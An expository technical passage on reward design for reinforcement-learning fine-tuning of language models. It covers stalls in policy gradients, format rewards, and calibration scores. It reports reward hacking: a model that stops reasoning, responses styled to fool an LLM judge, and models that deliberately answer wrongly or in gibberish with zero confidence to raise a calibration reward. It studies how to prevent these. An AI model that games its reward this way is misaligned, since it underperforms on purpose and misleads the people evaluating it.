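With the three-term reward from the worked example, success can become rarer while the total reward rises. A right answer with confidence 1 earns 3, a well-formed wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 2, and a well-formed wrong answer with confidence 1 earns 1. Suppose these are the only outputs, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.1%, 20% and 79.9%, respectively.

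Let $a$ be the probability of a right answer and $b$ the probability of giving up. As long as $a$ is tiny, the gradient formula from Mei and colleagues implies, for small steps, that

$$a \propto \sqrt{b(1-b)}.$$

While $b$ rises from 20% to 50%, $a$ increases by a quarter, and then it falls. When the policy gives up 99% of the time, it produces a right answer about once in 4,000 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 at the start. Right answers have a positive advantage throughout, but they become rarer because giving up gains probability faster and the probabilities have to sum to 1.

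If we continue the calculation with exact gradients, the rate of right answers falls to about 1 in 24,000 before it recovers. Right answers take over after roughly 27,000 units of time, where one unit corresponds to a gradient step with learning rate 1. If giving up earned only 1 point, the same as a confident wrong answer, right answers would take over after roughly 300 units. The best policy is the same under both rewards.

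Halving the initial success rate roughly doubles the delay when giving up earns nothing extra, and roughly quadruples it when giving up earns the extra point. Real training also has to sample the right answers. With 1,000 rollouts per batch, a success rate of 1 in 24,000 yields about one right answer every 24 batches, so a delay that is long in theory may last an entire real run.

When a policy puts nearly all its probability on one inferior output, updates against below-average outputs reinforce that choice and can initially lower the probability of the best output. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping and note that escape can be exponentially slow. Their remedy multiplies each part of the update by a gate that depends on the output's advantage and on how improbable the output was. For a limiting form of this rule, they prove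 that the time to escape grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio.

The proofs cover bandits (problems with a single choice and an immediate reward) and tabular problems with several steps. Mei and Osband also give a counterexample that limits the theory. Even so, in an experiment on images of handwritten digits, a neural network that shared its weights across all inputs recovered from bad starting points faster with their rule than with the standard policy gradient. Because the rule does not change the reward, the improvement supports treating this kind of delay as stalled learning.

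### Interference between skills that share weights

In a language model, the same weights determine the probabilities of every output on every prompt, so an update for one skill can damage another. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyse the smallest case in which this leads to plateaus in *Ray Interference*. A policy chooses between two actions in each of two situations. Action 1 is right in situation 1, and action 2 in situation 2. Each situation has its own adjustable weight, but a shared weight favours one action over the other in both.

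Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations. They measure interference with the cosine of the angle between the gradients of $J_1$ and $J_2$. A positive value means that learning one skill also helps the other, and a negative value means that it harms it. Here the value is $-1/2$ everywhere. For each skill, let $g = J(1-J)$, the same expression as the gradient in the two-outcome example. In the limit of infinite batches and very small steps, $J_1$ changes at the rate

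$$\dot{J}_1 = g_1\,(2g_1 - g_2),$$

and $J_2$ follows the same equation with the indices swapped. The first term in the brackets is what the skill gains from its own updates, and the second is what it loses to the other skill's. If the policy acts correctly 5% of the time in situation 1 and 30% of the time in situation 2, the rates are about $-0.005$ and $+0.078$. The stronger skill improves and the weaker one gets worse, so the policy heads for a state in which it has mastered situation 2 and almost never succeeds in situation 1.

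That state is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead upwards. Learning is very slow near it. Schaul and colleagues show that a policy that starts near zero, in a uniformly random direction, is more likely than not to start in a region where one skill improves at the other's expense. In simulations with low initial performance, about 20% of runs crossed a plateau where learning speed fell to $10^{-5}$ or less. With eight situations instead of two, most learning curves eventually looked like staircases, and each plateau took exponentially longer to cross than the one before.

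The plateaus require both negative interference between skills and a policy that generates its own training data, so it gets little data on skills it rarely shows. The plateaus disappeared when each skill had its own network. They also disappeared when Schaul and colleagues trained the same policy directly on the correct actions, even though the interference remained. In that case, the gradient for each skill contained the factor $1-J$ instead of $J(1-J)$. Sampling actions uniformly at random also removed the plateaus.

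In this model, $J_1$ and $J_2$ measure success in different situations, whereas the format and correctness terms of a composite reward score the same output, which can earn both. Whether the gradients of these two terms conflict depends on the model and the task. Schaul and colleagues stress that learning one skill can help another and that plateaus do not occur everywhere in deep reinforcement learning. Their analysis shows how an easy term could hold back a hard one, but it does not establish that format reward does so in language models.

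### When all outputs earn nearly the same

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero if the standard deviation of the reward, over outputs sampled from the policy, is small. The proof relies on the softmax and on the goal of maximising expected reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, the same expression as the gradient in the two-outcome example. It is close to zero when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

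They prove the same for PPO, an older method whose clipping GRPO adopted. Adam, an adaptive optimiser of the same family as AdamW, doesn't solve the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. Prompts with hardly any spread still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

Later work by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extends this to learned reward models. Shang and colleagues report its finding that even a reward model that ranks outputs accurately can slow training if the rewards it gives them vary too little.

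For a composite reward, however, a large spread in the total can be misleading. In the group of eight wrong answers, the standard deviation was 0.48, all of it from format. A large spread at the start of training can also mislead. Shang and colleagues compare a reward that gives partial credit to a mediocre output with one that gives it none. Partial credit produces more variance at first but slower progress later, because the variance falls sharply once the policy mostly produces the mediocre output. In the give-up calculation above, the extra point for giving up makes the initial variance about 40 times larger, but the policy takes about 90 times longer to reach right answers.

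### Reward errors that do no harm, and some that help

Shang and colleagues conclude that rewarding a wrong answer does not always slow training. They call any difference between the training reward and the true reward an error, and they sort errors by their effect on policy gradient training. Some errors are harmful, as when partial credit for a bad output traps the policy. Others are harmless or even speed up learning.

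A reward error is usually harmless if the wrongly scored output still gets less reward than the policy's initial average. Such an output has a negative advantage from the start, and with exact gradients the average only rises during training, so the output doesn't become more likely unless it shares features with better ones. The same format point can therefore affect models differently. A well-formed wrong answer scores above average and becomes more likely if most of a model's outputs are malformed, but if nearly all of them are well-formed, it scores about average and the format point changes little.

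Errors on outputs the policy almost never produces also have little effect, because the softmax gradient multiplies each output's influence by its probability. Shang and colleagues prove that training with and without such errors leads to nearly the same policy for a limited time. The probability their guarantee allows for the wrongly scored outputs shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a rare exploit can still grow in a long run.

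The reward errors that help are those that give a mediocre output less than it deserves. Even if admitting ignorance is better than making a confident mistake, withholding credit for the admission may lead the policy to right answers sooner, because the policy no longer concentrates on admitting ignorance. Shang and colleagues prove this for a single prompt, exact gradients and outputs with no features in common, when the best output is rare enough at the start. If the best output has initial probability $\pi_0$, reaching a near-optimal policy takes time at least of order $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ when the mediocre output gets credit and at most of order $\pi_0^{-1}$ when it doesn't. In a small simulation with rewards of 1, 0.8 and $-1$, a policy that began with half its probability on the mediocre output stalled there under the true reward, but moved directly to the best output when the mediocre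 one earned $-1$.

### When partial reward leads towards the task

The result can reverse when outputs have features in common. In the model used by Shang and colleagues, each output $y$ has a feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its logit changes at the rate

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y) \rangle,$$

where the sum runs over all outputs $z$, $A(z)$ is the advantage of $z$, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive for similar features and negative for opposed ones. If the mediocre output has a positive advantage and resembles the best output, every push towards the mediocre one also raises the best one. If their features are opposed, the same push lowers it.

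When the mediocre and best outputs have similar features, partial credit no longer causes the longer delay, under some conditions on the lengths of the feature vectors. If the similarity is strong enough, withholding partial credit prevents the policy from ever becoming near-optimal, because penalising the mediocre output also holds down the probability of the best one. When the features are opposed, partial credit can trap the policy permanently, even though some weights would make the best output almost certain. This permanent failure goes beyond the result of Mei and colleagues, whose guarantee of eventual success depends on each output having its own logit.

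Partial credit for a partly correct derivation plausibly helps, since many of the derivation's steps also belong in a full solution. A blank answer with confidence zero shares little with a solution apart from the format. But a designer can't determine these inner products from the text of two answers, so they can use the theory to decide what to look for, but not to establish in advance whether a given kind of partial credit will help.

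Withholding partial credit can also fail. In the experiment that trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, the all-or-nothing reward succeeded in only about half the runs when one instruction was much easier at first. In the other runs, the model learned neither instruction. These runs used 96 outputs per prompt, and outcomes varied even with the same random seed. When the model initially followed both instructions about equally often, the all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards both tended to work.

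Partial credit has a clearer advantage when the policy almost never fully solves the task at the start, because an all-or-nothing reward then has almost nothing to reinforce. Shang and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues, who got better results by starting with partial rewards and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards than by using all-or-nothing rewards throughout. The switch matters because partial credit can hinder training once the policy has found some complete solutions.

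Outside such controlled settings, the categories predict only part of what happens. Shang and colleagues used them to adjust a standard accuracy score for reward models, then tested the adjusted score with 13 reward models and four language models. It was usually better than the standard score at predicting which reward model would improve a language model most, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

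### A passing phase or a lasting stall

Learning the easy term first is often harmless. Suppose the policy has learned the format, so all eight rollouts in a group are well-formed, and one of them is correct. That rollout earns 2 and the others earn 1, which gives advantages of about $+2.65$ and $-0.38$. The format point cancels because every rollout has it, so the update depends only on correctness. If correct answers keep appearing, the focus on format is temporary.

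For that to happen, the policy's outputs have to stay diverse enough that eight attempts at a problem have a chance of including a right answer. Varied wording helps little if every output is a non-answer. A more useful measure is the share of prompts on which a group contains both right and wrong answers, because it shows directly how often the correctness term affects an update.

Whether the success rate is rising or falling is as informative as its level. If right answers are rare but becoming more common while the easy term improves, longer training will probably help. If they are becoming rarer, as in the give-up calculation, the decline may last longer than the training budget, so methods that raise the success rate directly are more likely to help.

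An easy term can help a model learn the task if it teaches a skill the task also needs. For example, once a model learns to put its answer in the required place, the checker can detect right answers it would otherwise have missed. But a model that learns to skip the attempt and state zero confidence stops doing the reasoning that a right answer needs. Even learning a necessary skill may not be enough. The robot arm in the brick-stacking task learned to grasp but still stalled before stacking.

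Schaul and colleagues suggest tracking each component separately in individual runs, because averaging over many runs can smooth plateaus away. To find a plateau's cause, they propose giving the components separate networks, which removes interference, or fixing the training data, so that weak performance no longer limits the data the policy can learn from. If the plateau disappears after either change, the combination of interference and self-generated data probably caused it. For a composite reward, the simplest check is to plot correctness on its own and see whether it starts to rise once format has levelled off.

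## Format terms: when well-formed answers stay wrong

Language models usually learn the required format early in training, but their answers do not always become more accurate. In some experiments accuracy rose along with format compliance, in others it stayed flat, and in one it collapsed. The outcome depends largely on what the format check tests and what the model could do before training.

### How a program scores format

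The simplest format check looks for tags. *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's bachelor's thesis on training a small language model, requires the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the final number inside another. For mathematics, the program often looks for a box around the final answer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives code for a strict version that rejects any output without exactly one box command, and otherwise returns whatever appears before the matching closing brace.

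Some designers subtract points for a missing box instead of adding points for including one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a penalty of 0.5 and a total reward that cannot fall below zero. Under that rule, a boxed wrong answer with worthless reasoning gets zero reward.

If the output is a computer program, the checker can run it. In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write programs that solve word problems about decisions over time, such as how much stock a warehouse should order each week. The model earns a reward of 0.2 if its program runs and returns a value of the right type, and another 0.8 if the value is correct.

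Each of these format checks looks only at the output $y$ and never at the question $x$. If some output $y^*$ passes the check once, it passes for every question:

$$f(y^*) = 1 \quad \text{for all } x.$$

A boxed 7 can earn the format reward even when it is the wrong answer, and so, presumably, can a program that just prints 0. Because the same formatting works for questions with different answers, updates from different prompts can reinforce the same formatting habit. This is another reason to expect format to improve faster than correctness, besides the fact that the policy usually starts out producing well-formed answers more often than correct ones.

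### Training on format alone

In a small open testbed, a researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K, sampling eight outputs per problem. The researcher prompted the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in tags. One run rewarded only format. The share of well-formed outputs rose from 0.438 to 0.968 within 20 steps and ended at 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The accuracy measure took the last number in the output as the answer, with or without tags, so missing tags cannot explain the fall.

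According to the researcher, once nearly every output is well-formed, the advantages shrink to zero and no signal protects accuracy. This explains why accuracy did not recover, but not why it fell. Accuracy was already down to 0.060 by step 20, so most of the damage came during the updates that taught the format. The result comes from a single run with 50 evaluation problems. The drop is much too large to be sampling noise on those problems, but another run might have gone differently.

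One further run rewarded only accuracy, which rose from 0.258 to 0.335, while the share of well-formed outputs fell from 0.390 to 0.062. Another weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3, and both improved, accuracy to 0.325 and format to 0.838. The researcher had expected the easy format term to crowd out the harder accuracy term.

The starting accuracy may explain why it did not. If every problem were equally hard, a model that is right 25.8% of the time would produce at least one right answer in about 91% of groups of eight, so it could earn the correctness reward from the first step. The testbed shows that a format term can do great harm when it is the whole reward, and that it did no visible harm alongside a correctness term the model could already earn. It does not test a reward that includes correctness when the model almost never answers correctly.

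Verma describes that case in a chapter on cold starts. The format reward climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near zero, because the model "takes the easy points and stops there". The mechanism is plausible and agrees with the gradient calculations, but the chapter presents no measurements of the pattern and names no model, dataset or run. It includes only a drawn figure and a remark that practitioners often report the problem in online threads, although other chapters give numbers from Verma's own training runs. The closest measured case is the GPQA experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which format improved sharply and accuracy barely moved.

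A policy can also keep earning the answer and format rewards while dropping the behaviour they were meant to encourage. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a Qwen3 model to reason about two research ideas and then name the better one. The reward covered the final answer and the format. Near step 24,000 the outputs became very long and the reward dropped sharply. Then the outputs shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format and the answer, and the reward returned to about its earlier level.

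The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking. The model had stopped reasoning, but it had not sacrificed correct answers for format reward, because the recovered reward included the answer term. Neither term rewarded reasoning, and the model seems to have predicted the label about as well without it on this task.

### How much weight format should get

Zhou and colleagues tested several weights for the format term, which rewards code that runs. They first trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate about 113,000 worked solutions, which brought its score to 34.1% on a benchmark of 132 textbook problems. They then trained it with GRPO under five versions of the reward, each with format and correctness weights that added up to 1.

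| Format weight | Easy problems (90) | Hard problems (42) | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 31.0% | 41.7% |
| 0.05 | 61.1% | 33.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.2 | 66.7% | 40.5% | 58.3% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 35.7% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 53.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |

A small format weight helped a lot. Code that crashes cannot produce a right answer, so a model that learns to write running code has learned part of the task. Tags are different because a model can solve a problem without them.

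Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower result at a weight of 0.5 to reward hacking. They say the model collects the easy reward by writing simple code that runs, and avoids the harder reasoning. There are several reasons to doubt this explanation.

Even when the format term has a weight of 0.5, a correct program earns 1 and a program that merely runs earns 0.5. The best policy still solves the problems, so at worst the learner stalled before reaching it. The model trained with this reward solved 64 problems, compared with 55 for the model trained without a format term. If it had learned mainly to write code that merely runs, it should have solved fewer.

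When the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the number of problems the model solved fell from 60 to 48 on the easy set, but only from 17 to 16 on the hard set. If the model had been falling back on trivial code where reasoning was too difficult, we would expect a larger drop on the hard set.

GRPO's advantage calculation suggests a milder explanation. When a group contains no right answer, its rewards differ only in the format term. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a format weight of 0.05 gives the same advantages as a weight of 0.5. On problems the model cannot solve at all, any non-zero weight therefore trains it equally strongly to write code that merely runs. The weight changes the advantages only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer from code that runs, and a program that fails to run.

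Zhou and colleagues sampled four outputs per problem. Suppose one is right, two are programs that run but give a wrong answer, and one crashes. At a format weight of 0.2, the right answer gets an advantage of $+1.69$, the wrong answers $-0.39$ each, and the crash $-0.91$. At 0.5, these advantages become $+1.41$, $0$ and $-1.41$, so training reinforces the right answer less and no longer discourages the wrong ones. Such groups can arise only where the model sometimes succeeds, which would fit a loss concentrated on the easier problems. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody has tested it on these runs.

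Zhou and colleagues report how often the code ran only for their final model, trained with a weight of 0.2, whose programs ran on 85.7% of the problems. The reward-hacking explanation would gain support if nearly all programs ran at a weight of 0.5 but fewer were correct. The paper also gives only one result per weight, with no spread over repeated runs. A weight of 0.2 beat 0.3 by only six problems, so the exact best weight is uncertain.

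The total reward available from easy components is a poor guide to how much accuracy suffers. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K problems with three different rewards, running each five times. The model reached 48.4% accuracy with a reward of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for format. It reached only 22.8% and 29.9% with two more elaborate rewards, which added terms for length, repetition and, in one of them, phrases such as "Step 1:". Yet according to the published formulas, a well-formed wrong answer could earn at most 0.09 and 0.19 under those two rewards, compared with 0.2 under the simple one.

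Pradipta blames conflicts between the terms. It may also matter that a pass-or-fail format check stops affecting the updates once every output passes it, whereas scores for length and repetition still vary between outputs and continue to influence training.

### When rewarding format improves accuracy

The strongest evidence in favour of format rewards comes from a model that was already good at mathematics. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems. Their format check used a symbolic mathematics library to test whether the answer was a valid expression, without comparing it with the correct answer.

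Training on format reward alone raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 36.6% to 51.6%, compared with 53.0% for training on correctness. The two accuracy curves were almost the same for the first 15 steps, which accounted for more than 85% of the total improvement. After that, the model trained on format alone barely improved, even with 100 steps of training.

A second reward without reference answers did better still, reaching 56.8%. Xin and colleagues added a length score that peaks when the response uses half the maximum length and can raise the reward only if the format is right. However, more than half of this version's lead over correctness training comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where it solved two more. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the two methods perform about equally well than that this one is better.

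An ideal optimiser could earn the full reward without solving any mathematics, by writing padding of the right length followed by any valid expression in the right place. The reward therefore has the wrong optimum, but accuracy still improved because the short training run moved the model only part of the way towards it, and answers got better over that part. Length rewards can also hurt accuracy. When Xin and colleagues tried a reward that added correctness to a score rising steadily with length, the responses soon outgrew the limit. By step 54 the system was cutting off 52.9% of them, and accuracy suffered badly.

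Xin and colleagues argue that a reward that ignores the answer can still improve the answers because the model already had the skills. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the untrained model and the model trained on format alone each solved 94.0% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. On a single attempt, with the most probable token chosen at each step, the untrained model scored 50.8% and the trained model 72.6%. Training had made right answers more frequent without noticeably widening the set of problems the model could solve.

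Part of the gain probably came from better formatting. In another test on MATH500, averaged over 64 sampled answers per problem, the untrained model's answers were well-formed 87.3% of the time and correct 61.7% of the time. After format training, the figures were 96.3% and 70.1%. If malformed answers never count as correct, accuracy among well-formed answers rose only from about 71% to 73% with format training, compared with about 78% after correctness training. On this rough estimate, most of the gain from format training in this test came from answers that the checker could now read, while correctness training also improved the answers themselves.

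The half-billion-parameter testbed shows the same effect more clearly. In one run, the accuracy reward counted only answers inside the tags. By that measure, accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270 during training, while the share of well-formed outputs rose from 0.417 to 0.890. When the last number in the output was scored as the answer, with or without tags, accuracy rose only from 0.265 to 0.282. The first measure alone would make the model look nearly three times as good at arithmetic after training.

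These gains do not carry over to every model. Xin and colleagues expect little improvement if the base model is weak, and they tested only one base model. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found gains from weak signals in some model families, so a result from one family is hard to generalise. Format training helped the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and ruined the half-billion-parameter one. Model strength may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different data and format checks, so the cause is unclear.

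A training run that rewards only format is a useful control. Xin and colleagues saw an improvement of 16.4 percentage points when they rewarded correctness, but rewarding format alone produced 15.0. Without the format-only run, nearly all of the improvement would have wrongly appeared to come from checking answers.

### When formatting fools the judge

Formatting can also raise the reward when the reward has no format term. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a run that trained Qwen3-4B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. GPT-4o, a larger language model, compared each answer with a reference and scored it 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. After about 400 steps, judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions held out of training, rose from about 5% to about 95%.

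Most of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. In a check on 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer. Of the accepted responses, 85% did not contain it. Searching for the reference answer in the text can miss correct paraphrases, but they seem unlikely to account for a gap this large. The post does not explain why the judge accepted 95% of responses on the training curve but only 31.3% in this check.

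The model had learned to write longer responses with headings, bullet points and invented sections labelled "Key context". To test whether this style was responsible, Su had GPT-4o restructure the responses of other models without changing their answers. This raised the judge's acceptance rate for the untrained model on SimpleQA from 5.3% to 17.3%. Five rounds of judging the same responses gave almost the same result, so the judge's bias was consistent.

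Here the main term itself was faulty. Plotting correctness separately from the other terms would not have revealed the problem, because the plot would have shown the same inflated judgments that the model trained on. An independent check as simple as searching for the reference answer exposed the error.

The failure appeared in only one of 16 combinations of model and training mix. Su then replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. That is encouraging, but an exploit that appeared in one of 16 runs could take some time to reappear even if the judge had not changed.

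## When a calibration term rewards being wrong

A calibration term can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one, even though, unlike a format check, it depends on whether the answer is right. Meteorologists developed these scores for forecasters, who cannot influence the weather, whereas a language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts.

### How forecasters split the Brier score

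Let $a$ be 1 on a day when it rains and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be the forecast probability of rain. Among the days with forecast $q$, let $\bar a(q)$ be the share on which it rains. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(q-a)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(q-\bar a(q))^2]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\bar a(q))}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

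*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives this by first grouping the days by forecast, which separates the forecaster's miscalibration from the variation in weather among days with the same forecast. It then uses the law of total variance to rewrite that variation as the overall variance of the weather minus the part that the forecasts account for.

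Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts have no resolution, so her Brier score equals the uncertainty, $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. A second forecaster announces 50% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and both figures are accurate. His resolution is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so his score is 0.17.

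The constant forecast is the only perfectly reliable forecast with zero resolution, as *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses its score, which equals the uncertainty, as a benchmark. A useful forecaster has to score lower, so its resolution must exceed its miscalibration. The same decomposition exists for every strictly proper score, according to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). For the log score, the uncertainty of an event with frequency $m$ is its entropy, $-m\ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m)$, which also falls to zero when the event always happens or never does.

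### A model can remove its own uncertainty

Both forecasters face the same uncertainty of 0.21 because it comes from the climate. When a language model states confidence in its own answers, the event being forecast is that the answer is right. The event's frequency $m$ is therefore the model's accuracy, and the uncertainty is $m(1-m)$. A model with 30% accuracy can reduce this uncertainty from 0.21 to zero by answering every question wrongly. If it also states zero confidence each time, it gets the give-up policy's perfect Brier score.

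The Brier term alone can penalize a model for becoming more accurate. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has a Brier score of 0.16. If it improves to 50% and always states 50%, it is just as well calibrated, but its score worsens to 0.25.

Economists have studied related problems in paying experts for advice. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that standard scoring models assume experts care only about their score, then considers experts who also gain from the decision they influence. A language model can raise its score by changing the event it predicts, even without such an outside interest.

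*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) discusses a closer parallel, in which a decision maker follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the chosen action. Suppose an adviser predicts how likely each of two projects is to succeed, the client funds the one with the higher figure, and the adviser's pay depends on the Brier score for that project. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B is certain to fail. If the adviser predicts honestly, the client funds A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser instead announces 0% for A and 1% for B, the client funds B, which fails, and the score is a nearly perfect 0.0001.

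One remedy in *Beyond Self-Resolution* is to reward the value of the recommended action, judged against an outside outcome. A correctness reward does the same for an answer, but it must be large enough to outweigh what the policy can gain by being predictably wrong.

### The expected reward of an honest attempt

To see how large, take a model that is right with probability $p$ and states exactly that confidence. Its expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$. If a right answer earns 1 and the Brier score has weight $k$, the expected reward is

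$$W(p) = p - k\,p(1-p) = (1-k)\,p + k\,p^2.$$

With $k = 1$, this is $p^2$, the extra reward that an honest attempt earned over giving up in the three-term example, and it increases as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. With $k = 2$, it is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $0 < p < 1/2$. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under either weight, so with the Brier term doubled, an attempt earns more reward than giving up only when $p > 1/2$, the same threshold as when the correctness weight was halved earlier.

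The log score replaces the squared error with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Together with a correctness reward of 1, an honest attempt then earns

$$W(p) = p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and about 0.648.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
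| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the Brier term doubled, expected reward falls until the chance of being right, $p$, reaches 25%. It then rises, but an attempt doesn't break even until 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns slightly more if it improves to 31%, but much more if it stops trying and earns zero. Under the log score, expected reward starts rising at about 27%.

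These curves matter because a model can always lower its own accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a model that can answer a question correctly with probability $c$ but sometimes answers in gibberish. By choosing how often to do so, it can lower its chance of being right to any $p$ below $c$ and honestly report $p$ as its confidence. If $W(p) > W(c)$, this raises its expected reward, and they call it confidence reward hacking.

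For any proper scoring rule, $W$ is convex (it curves upward), so its maximum on the interval from 0 to $c$ lies at one of the ends. Mixing in some gibberish therefore never earns more than both making a best attempt every time and writing only gibberish. For each question, the reward-maximising policy makes its best attempt if its chance of being right is above the break-even point, and writes gibberish otherwise.

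Suppose a model can answer 90% of the easy questions in a dataset correctly and 30% of the hard ones, and each kind makes up half the dataset. With the Brier term doubled, honest attempts earn an average of 0.72 on easy questions and −0.12 on hard ones. Giving up on the hard questions earns 0 on each, which raises the average reward from 0.30 to 0.36 but lowers accuracy from 60% to 45%. If the model had started training at 35% accuracy, its designers would see a ten-point rise and might not notice that it had stopped attempting half the questions. Tan and colleagues warn that rising overall accuracy can hide this problem.

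### How large the correctness reward has to be

Damani and colleagues prove that the plain sum of correctness and a Brier term avoids this problem. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. When confidence is set this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

The first part is quick to prove. The correctness reward does not depend on the stated confidence, so adding it to a proper scoring rule leaves the best confidence unchanged. For the second part, let $S(q, 1)$ be the penalty for stating confidence $q$ when the answer is right, $S(q, 0)$ the penalty when it is wrong, and $\lambda$ the reward for a right answer. The expected reward of an honest attempt is then

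$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0),$$

and its slope works out as

$$W'(p) = \lambda - \big(S(p,1) - S(p,0)\big).$$

The slope has no terms for the change in confidence, because honest confidence already minimises the expected penalty and a tiny change in it costs nothing. The reward for an honest attempt therefore never falls as $p$ rises if and only if

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

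The published proof has sign errors in the definition of $W$ and in the final line for its slope, but the condition is correct.

The left-hand side is the extra penalty for being right after stating confidence $p$. At low confidence this penalty is positive, because the forecast is further from the outcome when the answer is right than when it is wrong. The correctness reward must be at least as large. For the Brier score, the extra penalty is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which is never more than 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. For the log score, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite correctness reward is large enough for every $p$.

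Damani and colleagues prove that if the extra penalty for being right is bounded, some finite correctness reward is large enough to remove the incentive to answer wrongly, but a designer still has to check that the chosen reward is large enough. Summaries of this result often credit the Brier score's boundedness alone. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that boundedness closes off the strategy of giving wrong answers with near-zero confidence. But twice the Brier score is also bounded, since it never exceeds 2, and a correctness reward of 1 does not make it safe. With no correctness reward at all, the best policies under the Brier score include one that never answers correctly.

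An unbounded score can also be nearly harmless. If a right answer earns 10 and the log score has weight 1, giving up beats an honest attempt only when the chance of being right is below about 1 in 8,100. Tan and colleagues therefore expect little hacking in practice when the log score's weight is below about a tenth of the correctness reward. A lower limit on the stated confidence removes the remaining incentive to give up if the correctness reward is large enough. In their experiments, the limit was $1/202$, for which a correctness reward of $\ln 201 \approx 5.3$ is enough.

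### Conditions for a scheme that cannot be hacked

Tan and colleagues generalise the theorem to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer may vary with the stated confidence. Their scheme is a pair of smooth functions: a right answer with confidence $q$ earns $f(q)$ and a wrong one earns $g(q)$. They call it non-hackable if it satisfies three properties:

1. The reward for a right answer never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
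2. For every chance $p$ of being right, stating $q = p$ gives the highest expected reward.
3. With honest confidence, the expected reward never falls as $p$ rises.

In the strict version, stating one's honest confidence is the only way to maximize expected reward, and the expected reward always rises with $p$. A plain correctness reward of 1 or 0 meets only the weak version, because the stated confidence doesn't affect it.

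They prove that a scheme is non-hackable if and only if there is a function $h$, never positive, with

$$f'(q) = (q-1)\,h(q), \qquad g'(q) = q\,h(q),$$

and, in the limit as confidence approaches zero,

$$f(0) \ge g(0).$$

The two equations relate the slopes of $f$ and $g$ so that the expected reward changes with the stated confidence $q$ at the rate $(q-p)\,h(q)$. Since $h$ is never positive, increasing $q$ never lowers the expected reward when $q$ is below $p$ and never raises it when $q$ is above $p$, so stating $q = p$ is optimal. If $h$ is negative everywhere, the scheme is strictly non-hackable.

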